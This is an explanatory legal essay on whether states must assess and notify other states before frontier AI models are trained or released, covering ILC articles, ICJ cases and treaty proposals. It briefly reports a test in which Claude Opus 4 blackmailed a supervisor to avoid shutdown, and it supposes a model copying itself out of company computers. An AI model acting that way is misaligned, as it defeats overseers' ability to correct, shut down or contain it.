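# International notification and impact assessment of frontier AI training and deployment

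## What prior assessment and notification duties are, and how a frontier model is made

International notification and impact assessment of frontier AI is the idea that a state should study the harm a very capable AI model could do abroad, tell other states before anyone trains or releases the model, and talk with them about reducing the risk. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. States developed this procedure long before frontier AI existed, for smelters, dams, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, whose smoke, water or fallout can cross a border. For such projects, the steps come in a fairly settled order. AI models are also made in stages, from planning to release, and most of the difficulty in designing a duty for AI comes from matching the steps of the procedure to those stages.

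### The sequence of duties

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains the fullest general version of the procedure. The Commission is the United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Its Articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences" (whether AI training meets that condition is a separate question). "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The risk can be a low probability of disaster or a high probability of lesser harm. The state of origin is the one where the activity takes place, or which has jurisdiction or control over it. An affected state is one likely to suffer the harm, and it need not share a border with the state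 of origin.

In December 2010, Costa Rica began building Route 1856, a road planned to run 159.7 km, including 108.2 km along the San Juan River, whose waters belong to Nicaragua (International Court of Justice, 2015). Two months into the work, Costa Rica declared a state of emergency in the border area, and it later argued that the decree excused it from assessing the road's environmental impact. Nicaragua sued in December 2011. The Court decided the case on general international law, but the facts also illustrate what the Articles would have required of Costa Rica at each step.

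First, under Article 6, the government would have had to require its own prior authorisation for the road, whether a ministry or a private firm was building it. Authorisation is also required for any major change to a risky activity, and for any change that would make a harmless activity risky. If the operator breaks the terms, the state has to respond, if necessary by ending the authorisation.

Article 7 requires a state to base its decision to authorise an activity on a prior assessment of the harm the activity could do in other states. The Commission left the contents largely to national law, but the assessment must at least evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment across the border, because otherwise the affected state cannot judge the risk it faces. The operator normally does the assessment under state guidelines, but the Commission presumed that the state would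 appoint an authority to evaluate the result and would accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

If the assessment had indicated a risk of significant harm from soil washing off the works into the river, Article 8 would have obliged Costa Rica to notify Nicaragua in good time and to hand over the assessment with the technical information behind it, including both the raw data and Costa Rica's own analysis. The state of origin may not decide on authorisation until the other state replies or six months pass, a wait called a standstill period.

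Either state can then ask for consultation under article 9. They agree on a timetable at the start and look for preventive measures that balance their interests, weighing factors such as the degree of risk, the value of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention and whether the activity could be carried out elsewhere. They do not have to reach agreement on these measures. If the talks fail, Costa Rica may build its road, though it must still take Nicaragua's interests into account. The Commission deliberately gave the affected state no veto. It recalled the 1957 Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain over a river diversion, in which the tribunal noted that an affected state acting in bad faith could paralyse genuine negotiations.

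Under article 11, a state that has not been notified may ask the state of origin to apply article 8 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity puts it at risk. It must document those grounds, and the Commission wanted "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the state of origin still sees no duty to notify, it must give its reasons in writing and, if the other state is not satisfied, consult with it. During the consultations, the state of origin must, if asked, arrange feasible measures to minimise the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time.

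Two more provisions matter for AI. Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The exception is narrow, because the state must still provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. Article 17 requires the state of origin to warn the affected state of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means". This is incident notification, which, unlike the duties described above, applies when the trouble has already begun.

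### Due diligence, and which duties bind every state

The Articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's special rapporteur (lead drafter) when it finished them, recalled in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. As of July 2015, the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. They therefore bind states only where they match customary law, the rules that all states must follow because states generally observe them and accept them as law.

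The most firmly established customary rule is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states, and compliance is judged by due diligence. This is a standard of conduct, so a state does not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. It owes the care that the International Law Commission expected of "a good Government", which means informing itself about the risks, passing suitable laws, monitoring and enforcing, and taking more care where the hazard is greater. It must also keep up with technological change. Ignorance is only a partial excuse, because the test of risk is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. Where a company carries out the activity, the state must set up and apply a regulatory framework but need not take part in operations.

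Due diligence covers planning as well as operation, so a state can break the rule before any damage occurs. Costa Rica broke it by starting a road without first carrying out an impact assessment, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road caused significant harm. Dugard agreed with the Court on both points in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*.

The duty to assess has strong support in customary international law. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, quotes the Court's 2015 addition that a state must first determine whether such a risk exists, and that the duty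 to assess arises only if it does. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. In a companion case, the Court's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* found that Nicaragua's river dredging posed no risk of significant transboundary harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to assess, notify or consult.

Donoghue (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, accepted due diligence as the governing rule but doubted that state practice supported a duty to notify as detailed as the Court's. She pointed out that Costa Rica and Nicaragua were accusing each other of the same omissions, so neither had any incentive to show the Court contrary practice. She also objected to the timing of notice, because it was hard to see how Costa Rica could assess the road's effects properly without first asking Nicaragua, which alone could sample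 the river or permit Costa Rica to do so. That objection seems right, and it matters beyond rivers because a careless assessment can leave other states uninformed if notice depends on the state of origin's own finding of risk.

The Court returned to these duties in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, reads the opinion as treating impact assessment both as an element of due diligence and as an independent general requirement. Notification and consultation are also elements of due diligence. Foster stresses that customary duties bind states outside the relevant treaties, so the United States remains bound by customary law on climate change even after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes effect.

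Good legal authority therefore supports a duty to assess and, in some circumstances, duties to notify and consult. But the Court's 2015 wording contains no six-month limit, no ban on authorising the activity in the meantime and no equivalent of the suspension in article 11. The safer course for anyone who wants those features for AI is to write them into an agreement. The duty to warn of emergencies rests on older authority, the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 about mines in Albanian waters, in which the Court based the duty on "elementary considerations of humanity".

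The Espoo Convention, signed in 1991 and in force since 1997, makes the procedure a treaty duty for its parties, most of them European. It lists activities that call for assessment, such as oil refineries and thermal power stations, and requires the assessment document to cover at least nine items, including reasonable alternatives and gaps in knowledge. The state where the activity is planned must notify the affected state before the assessment, so that the affected state can take part.

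### How a developer makes a frontier model

A model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it responds to a user's input. Training sets these numbers. When planning a training run, a company chooses the size of the model and the data, runs smaller trials to predict how the full version will perform, and reserves data-centre capacity. At this stage it can estimate the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations the run will need, measured in FLOP. The model's capabilities are harder to forecast.

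In the pre-training run that follows, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text, computer code or other data. The company saves copies along the way and can test them, but the risk of theft begins with the first saved copy.

A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a usable product through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks whose results software can check, such as programming problems. The model learns to follow instructions, refuse some requests, use other software and carry out long pieces of work. It can also gain dangerous skills at this stage, so tests on the pre-trained model may understate what the finished one can do. Developers can make a series of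 later versions from the same pre-trained model.

Companies often start by using a model themselves. In this internal deployment, staff, or automated agents working for them, use the model before or without any release, including for research on its successors. A restricted release gives access to chosen outsiders, such as safety testers, government evaluators or a few customers. In a general release, anyone may use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the company or its partners control. Some developers also publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can copy, run and alter. Not every model passes through every stage, and the stages can overlap, as when staff use one version while its post-training continues.

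Each stage offers a moment for notice, but the later the notice, the less a reply from abroad can change.

| Stage | Possible moment for notice | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before the company commits computing capacity | Everything |
| Pre-training | At the start, or when compute or test results pass an agreed level | The run and the weights, unless someone has stolen a copy |
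| Post-training | Before a major new round, or after tests for dangerous abilities | The new version; the company can go back to an earlier copy |
| Internal deployment | Before staff or agents begin using the model | Access, but not the work the model has already done |
| Restricted release | Before outsiders get access | Access, but not what those outsiders have learned or made |
| General release | Before the public launch | The service, but not users' saved outputs or imitations trained on them |
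| Publication of weights | Before the upload | Nothing, once others have downloaded the file |

### Where the two sequences do not fit

Costa Rica knew which state its activity might affect, because that state lay across the river. The International Law Commission expected most hazardous activities to concern a few states, and it suggested international organisations as one channel for sharing information that might affect many. A model that helps someone break into computer networks or make a pathogen could cause harm in any country, however far from the data centre. Climate change is the nearest legal parallel. As Foster explains, the Court held that diffuse causes do not rule out the duty of prevention, and it considered notification "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to reduce the harm. A duty to notify is therefore conceivable even when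 there is no obvious neighbour, but the state of origin would still have to work out whom to tell.

Most frontier developers are private companies, and they know far more about their models than their governments do. The Commission faced a similar problem decades ago. Pemmaraju describes a 1989 draft under which the state of origin would have had duties only if it knew, or could have known, of the activity. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise. Many developing countries were unhappy with this presumption, with the Bhopal disaster in mind, in which gas leaked from a chemical plant in India controlled by an American company, Union Carbide. The states that host frontier developers are mostly richer and better staffed, but they too depend on what the company tells them. Article 8 raises a further problem because its standstill delays a government's decision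 to authorise an activity. Where a company may train a model without permission, there is no such decision to delay, and the state would first have to create a licence or some other power to delay training.

Model weights, unlike a road, can be copied and moved to other countries. The Commission allowed for activities that become dangerous later, such as a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes unsafe. Similarly, users sometimes discover abilities in an AI model that the developer's tests missed. A state can close a road it permitted or have a reservoir drained, but it cannot recall published weights. Someone in a third country may remove the model's safeguards and put it to a new use, and it is then unclear which state is the state of origin for the consequences.

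The last difficulty is that AI developers may release new versions only months apart, so the six-month reply period could outlast the version it concerns. A wait of that length is tolerable for a road or a chemical plant, which takes years to build. Article 6 might spare states from giving fresh notice of every small revision, since it requires new authorisation only for major changes. The Commission understood these as changes that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. Added production capacity might count as a major change to a factory, but somebody would have to decide how much further training, or what new ability, counts as major for a model.

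## Does existing international law already require notice of frontier AI work?

The 2001 Articles do not mention AI, and neither do the judgments that lawyers cite for the duties to assess, notify and consult. Anyone who thinks a government must already tell other states about a planned frontier model has to build the duty from general rules, roughly as follows:

1. Training or deploying a frontier model can create a risk of significant harm in other states.
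2. The risk counts even if disaster is unlikely.
3. The state of origin must therefore take reasonable care to prevent the harm, including harm by private companies.
4. Reasonable care includes assessing the risk in advance and notifying the states that could suffer.

This argument makes a duty of care over frontier AI plausible. It does not establish a duty of advance notice.

The claim about unlikely disasters is the easiest to defend, because the International Law Commission expressly included them in its definition of risk. It left out a very small chance of harm that is significant but not disastrous. The definition suits AI because most experts who warn of human extinction do not call it likely, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century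 at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The legal test is what a properly informed observer would have recognised. This is harder to apply to AI than to dams, because engineers agree that dams can burst, while AI researchers disagree about whether some of the dangers exist at all. Official statements reduce the difficulty a little, since governments that make them will find it hard to claim ignorance later. In 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and China's representative at that year's AI Safety Summit called the technology "uncertain, unexplainable".

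### The "physical consequences" problem

The Articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The International Law Commission added this condition to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality "in response to a natural law", and "not from an intervening policy decision". In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the Articles cover the risk that the depot blows up, because explosives are dangerous to store, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war, since that takes a further decision.

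If someone used a frontier model to shut down a foreign power grid, the damage might well be physical. But the training run would lead to that damage only through the attacker's choice, as stockpiled shells do damage only when an army fires them. The harm would also occur through software, which probably lacks the physical quality the Commission had in mind. Electronic signals are physical in a sense, but the Commission chose its wording to exclude monetary policy, even though bank transfers also travel as electronic signals.

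An engineered pathogen spreads through natural processes, so a laboratory that grows one is clearly carrying out an activity with physical consequences. The state of origin for that activity is the state where the laboratory is located. The developer of an AI model that helped the laboratory, who may be in another country, supplied something closer to advice, which the recipient still had to act on.

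Loss of control over a model fits the Articles best. If a model under test copied itself out of the company's computers and disrupted networks abroad, no user's decision would come between the company's work and the harm, as in the case of the exploding depot. The doubt about software would remain, and experts sharply dispute how likely such a loss of control is.

The stockpile example counts against a more generous reading of the condition, but that reading is reasonable and a court could adopt it. A criminal's choice is not a "policy decision" in any ordinary sense, and a government that lets companies distribute dangerous tools is not much like a finance ministry setting interest rates.

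Even on the generous reading, it is unclear which activity creates the risk. A training run harms nobody abroad until someone uses or steals the model, or it acts on its own, so deployment is closer to the harm than training is. The link between the developer and the harm weakens further when other companies build on the model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link some harmful AI systems to any jurisdiction. That worry applies more to copied models than to frontier training, which needs a very large data centre in a known place. A data centre near a border might require an ordinary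 impact assessment, but the assessment would cover its cooling water and generators rather than the model's capabilities.

### The Corfu Channel and no-harm rules

The International Law Commission limited its Articles to keep the topic manageable, and did not deny that custom might protect states against other kinds of harm. In *Handle with Care*, Coco and Dias (2024) look for that protection in two customary rules. They wrote in July 2021 for a handbook on AI and warfare, so their examples are mostly facial recognition, disinformation and autonomous weapons, and applying their argument to frontier models is an inference.

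The Corfu Channel principle, named after the case about mines in Albanian waters, forbids a state to knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, even if those acts cause no physical damage. Coco and Dias apply it to disinformation campaigns that exploit social media algorithms, which can violate a state's right to run its own affairs. The principle applies only if the host state knew of the act or had reason to know. They think AI often meets this condition, because researchers have documented how systems fail in situations they weren't trained for. In their view, if state A lets its companies use facial recognition on an ethnic group in state B that the software never learned to recognise, state A should have known that this could harm state B and its people.

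That reasoning is probably too broad to apply to general-purpose models. Every government knows that AI can fail or help a criminal in some way, and if such vague knowledge were enough, states would be answerable for almost anything. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites the Court's caution that the presence of a source of harm on a state's territory does not by itself show that the state knew of the harmful acts.

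Specific test results are better evidence of knowledge. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites a report by the developer Anthropic that, in a simulated test, its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Once a company has published such a result, its government would struggle to call similar behaviour unforeseeable.

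The no-harm rule, the customary duty to prevent significant harm across a border, applies as soon as there is a risk, so nobody has to prove knowledge of a particular act. Coco and Dias argue that the rule also covers non-physical harm. They note that it grew out of disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also quote the Commission's rapporteur, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to limit the topic to ecology. Their examples from state practice include lost revenue after a boundary settlement and anxiety about possible nuclear damage.

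This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The rapporteur's remark still concerned "the physical uses of territory". Anxiety about nuclear damage is not itself physical, but its cause is, and with AI the difficulty is whether the cause is physical. Coco and Dias also cite a 1936 convention against broadcasts that incite war and a telecommunications treaty that requires states to stop their electrical installations from disrupting networks in other countries. These treaties show that states can agree to prevent harm of this kind, but they also suggest that states have sometimes thought it necessary to put the duty in a treaty.

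### Breaking the duty before harm occurs

Coco and Dias come close to saying that a state can breach a duty to notify only after the disaster, which would make the duty worth little. They write that a state breaches the Corfu Channel principle only when an act against another state's rights takes place, and that it breaches the no-harm rule only when harm has occurred and it fails to compensate the victim. For the Corfu Channel principle, they rely on the general rule of state responsibility that a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event happens. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to genocide in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia.

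The rule that a breach requires harm suits an obligation to prevent an outcome but not an obligation to take a specific step beforehand. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay broke its treaty duty to inform and notify, although Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution. Costa Rica also breached its obligations by failing to assess the impact of its road, again without proof of harm. Coco and Dias themselves cite both cases to show that impact assessment is a duty to produce a specific result, which is hard to reconcile with a general requirement of harm. The International Law Commission also accepted that a state could be responsible for neglecting prevention even if the activity itself remained lawful.

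If the duty to assess covers AI at all, a state breaches it as soon as a risky training run starts without an assessment. A duty to notify has less legal support. The Court found that Costa Rica should have assessed the road's impact, but it did not decide whether Costa Rica also had to notify Nicaragua.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues avoid the Articles' condition about physical consequences by relying on the precautionary principle and the right to life. The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which states adopted in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that the principle has spread from the environment to public health and risky technologies, and that it is now a general principle of international law. The right to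 life obliges states not to kill people and also to protect them from threats such as companies' activities, diseases and landslides. They conclude that the two together oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

They openly cite the authorities against them, though mostly in the footnotes. In 1998, in a dispute about hormones in meat, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006, a WTO panel in a dispute over biotech products noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst restricts the principle to the environment. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declined to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. James Crawford, in a standard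 textbook, allowed a weaker reading in which precaution justifies regulation but does not require it.

The most useful authority on the other side is a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber held that due diligence requires a state to act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Yet even this chamber saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, so the cases do not yet support the claim that precaution is a general principle. There is better support for the narrower claim that a state that already owes due diligence must take plausible but unproven risks into account. This applies to AI only if some other rule first establishes a duty of due diligence.

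The right to life might be that rule. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, it considered the danger rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years, but found no violation of the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

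The main obstacle is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues confine that test to the protection of targeted individuals and treat dangers to the public at large differently. The distinction is fair up to a point, but the harm that an AI system could do is not known before the system exists in the way that a reservoir's danger to a town is known.

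Other critics attack precaution as policy. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are not, so regulation aimed at those risks should wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a technology think tank, warn that precaution would slow innovation and discourage adoption. Much of this criticism draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called the strong form of the precautionary principle paralysing. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The critics' objections apply mainly to bans and restrictive licences. Assessment and notice do not stop a project by themselves, and they would give regulators some of the knowledge McGinnis wants them to wait for.

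### From regulating to notifying

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and a state must take care over frontier AI, it could pass strict laws, license its developers and inspect them without notifying any other government. Druzin and colleagues defend a duty to regulate but leave the form of regulation open. The Just Security article makes the more modest claim that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision, on their territory. This obligation would cover harm from both malfunction and misuse. The measures the article recommends include testing before and after deployment, systems for detecting failures, and transparency about the use of the technology, but not notice to other governments.

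Coco and Dias offer the longest list of what a diligent state might do. It should have impartial experts assess an AI system's impact from conception to deployment, and consult academics and civil society. It should train the system's operators, make sure that people can override the system or switch it off, have a trusted body audit the algorithms, and pass adequate laws before authorising any technology that may affect human rights. States should also exchange the results of their legal reviews and of their research into AI's impact. That exchange is the closest thing to notice in the chapter, but the information comes after a review, has no particular recipient and need not concern a model that a company is about to build.

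A duty of care requires notice only if domestic measures are not enough, and there is a reasonable argument that they are not. Other governments can repair vulnerable networks or watch for an unusual outbreak of disease only if they know what to look for, and a domestic licence cannot replace those precautions. Druzin and colleagues cite in support the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, in which Ireland challenged a British nuclear fuel plant. The law of the sea tribunal ordered the two states to cooperate in exchanging information about the plant's risks because "prudence and caution" required it. This reasoning applies quite well to AI, but the order is weaker as precedent because it was a provisional measure between two neighbours about a known plant and a shared sea.

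The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. One of its members, Oyarzábal (2026), warned in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* against treating environmental practice as the template for other fields. He suggested seeing the no-harm rule as the general foundation and impact assessment as part of its environmental version. On that view, a state could owe its neighbours reasonable care over AI without owing them an impact assessment, let alone notice. But he also recalled that several states had argued, in the proceedings that led to the Court's 2025 climate opinion, for due diligence that extends beyond environmental harm.

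Governments' official positions on cyberspace, a useful guide to how they might treat AI, offer little support for advance notice. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. Finland, France and the Netherlands have called due diligence an obligation as well as a principle, according to Coco and Dias, while UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about its legal status, the knowledge it requires and the harm it covers. Under the experts' 2021 report, a state has knowledge if it is aware of an operation "or has been notified in good faith", but it does not have to monitor everything. This notice goes from the victim to the state of origin, the opposite direction from notice under article 8, and comes when the operation is already under way.

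The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding treaty on AI risks, has an article on international cooperation but does not set up a procedure for announcing planned models to other states.

Existing law gives much firmer support to a duty to warn of a known danger. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court found Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and did not warn approaching ships. The Court reached that result without relying on an environmental treaty. By analogy, there would be a serious argument that a government broke the law if it kept silent after learning that thieves had taken a dangerous model's weights, or that a model had escaped into foreign networks. This reasoning supports incident notification, but not a duty to tell other states that a company will begin training next month.

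The law may still change. Penelope Ridings, who leads the Commission's work on due diligence, asked in a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast whether the climate opinion could lead to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. The General Assembly's legal committee was due to discuss her first report from 26 October 2026, and states have been asked for examples of their practice to inform the second. A government that wants notice of frontier AI to become a customary duty could start giving notice itself and say publicly that it considers itself bound to do so.

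## Choosing how much the duty demands: notice, consultation or approval

Existing law settles little about advance notice, so governments that want a duty will have to negotiate one and decide how much it should demand. The weakest version would require a government to report what its companies have already done, while the strongest would let an international body refuse permission to train or deploy a model. The United States and China would give up the most because most frontier development takes place there, and a treaty can do little without them.

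### From information to approval

A duty to inform other states only after a model is finished demands the least of the state of origin, which gives up some secrecy about finished models but none about its plans. Other states find out what exists and can prepare for it, but they learn too late to influence its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a much stricter plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, includes such a duty in its early stages. Once a year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres. They would not share weights or algorithms. A developer could easily release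 and replace a model between exchanges.

Prior notice also reveals a timetable, which a rival might find as useful as any technical detail. It gives other states time to prepare, but nobody has to answer their objections. At the same stage of the MIRI plan, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. The proposal is a single line that doesn't specify a notice period or what a notice must contain, and other countries would not receive the notices. Scher and colleagues call the whole series of stages hypothetical and stop short of recommending it.

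A right to consultation would go beyond notice by letting a state demand talks about a model, but it would not give that state a veto. In those talks, a government might ask the developer's country to give the engineers who defend its power grid early access to the model. None of the AI proposals discussed here includes such a right. The MIRI draft describes its coalition as a forum for consultation, and an appendix suggests hotlines between American and Chinese officials, but no state could demand talks about a particular model. This gap is surprising because international law already requires consultation over some rivers and factories, whereas it gives no state a general power to approve another's projects.

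A standstill, such as the six months in the 2001 Articles, also requires the state of origin to wait, so other states can reply before the work begins. A different, undated version of the MIRI draft's article on training, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets the wait at 30 days, after which silence from an international agency counts as approval. But the agency can refuse permission, and it can extend the period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. The wait is therefore part of an approval procedure, and the states that a model might harm have no say in the agency's reply.

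The United States may soon have a domestic window of similar length. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The US government could use that time to notify other states, although this would be an addition to the scheme.

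If an international body must give approval, the state of origin gives up the decision, and whoever controls the body gains a veto. The MIRI draft takes this approach, as does part of the scheme outlined in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). Under that part, only a joint international laboratory could build certain risky models.

### A training run under the MIRI draft

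Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above a compute limit set slightly below what near-frontier models used in 2025. It does not restrict small runs, and only intermediate runs go through the procedure in Article IV. A new frontier model would therefore normally be banned, although the draft allows exceptions for larger runs in areas such as medical technology.

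Suppose a Canadian company plans a training run of intermediate size. Before the run starts, Canada must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, which the treaty would create. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, either at the facility or through a secure channel, and a log records their access. If they cannot see enough, they may deny the run. The body also agrees in advance on small changes the company may make during the run.

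American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing and be physically present at the facility. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors may refuse or demand changes. Article IV doesn't limit their reasons or set a deadline, so they could block the run by doing nothing. In the version on If Anyone Builds It, the run could go ahead after 30 days if the inspectors did nothing. A drafter has to choose between these defaults because an overworked agency will sometimes fail to answer.

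Once training begins, the technical body may monitor it and ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished one. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. But the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the coalition, and each member may veto the technical body's decisions. The draft would apparently let either country cancel a pause order against one of its own companies.

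The technical body passes information about declared runs to the United States and China so that they can make their own checks. Article IV does not entitle the other parties to this information, so Canada would declare its company's run to Washington and Beijing without learning about theirs. The version on If Anyone Builds It treats countries more equally, since the agency keeps declarations secret unless it finds a violation, and then gives every party enough information to judge the matter. But neither version requires anyone to tell a third country about a lawful run that might harm it, so on this point the strictest proposal offers affected states less than the 2001 Articles do.

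### A treaty that depends on a finding of danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would demand much less until a danger appeared. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed it in TIME in November 2024. The Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes it as a proposal to pause AI when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, determine that the risks have become unacceptable. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The TIME article adapted "if-then commitments" from researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The proposal was partly a response to people who think an immediate pause is premature, since work below the danger level would continue.

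The article left the institutes to decide how close was too close. For example, it suggested that a developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of its model was below 0.002%, which the article called the accepted safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite an American goal for reactors that is five times looser, a yearly chance of core damage below 0.01%. The difference hardly matters yet, because nobody can measure the risk of losing control of an AI model that precisely.

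The 2025 paper turned the idea into a procedure with two triggers. The institutes would set the first, a compute threshold that determines which models need oversight. Developers of those models then undergo audits of the model, information security and company governance. Institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and may ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. The second trigger is a finding of unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. The treaty's member states must then make sure development pauses.

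Scholefield and colleagues do not say what happens when an institute is unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable. They write that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is not unacceptable, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. The first standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the second puts it on the institutes. Doubt would be common because tests can miss dangerous abilities, and the paper quotes the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty would have to settle whether doubt is enough to require a pause.

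It would also have to settle whose judgment counts. The paper expects institutes to recognise one another's results, because security rules may allow each to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's judgment of American models. The paper offers no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also noted that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

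### Adding notification to a framework convention

States build a framework convention in two steps. The first treaty sets out aims and general obligations and usually creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Later agreements, called protocols, add the detail. The UN's 1992 climate convention is an example. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this form may be the most workable for a broad AI treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch a convention with nine possible protocols and would give early priority to one on AI safety.

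The proposed safety protocol would sort models into four tiers. Models of negligible global risk would face no common restrictions. For models of manageable risk, developers and users would need a licence under common standards. Only the joint laboratory could build and run models in the third tier, and nobody could build those in the highest until adequate safeguards existed. The suggested obligations are to allow no unacceptably risky AI, enforce common standards and cooperate with verification, but they do not include notification. However, the tiers apply to proposed models as well as existing ones, so somebody would have to report a plan before anyone could assess its risk.

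A notification duty would fit the two papers' model, though neither paper contains a draft of one. The parent convention might oblige its parties to share information about severe AI risks and to finish a notification protocol by a fixed date. The protocol would specify the trigger, the recipients, the contents and any waiting period. It would bind only the states that ratified it. The conference of the parties could adjust the technical details as AI models changed.

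The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 added a comparable duty to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The importing country must normally receive notice and give its consent before a first shipment of living modified organisms for release into the environment. Villalobos and Maas point out that the protocol took effect ten years after its parent convention. For the climate convention, the gap was eleven years for the Kyoto Protocol and twenty-two for the Paris Agreement. They also cite a faster case, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which took effect only four months after its parent. Because protocols can take years to take effect, a state that needs notice of next year's models cannot count on one.

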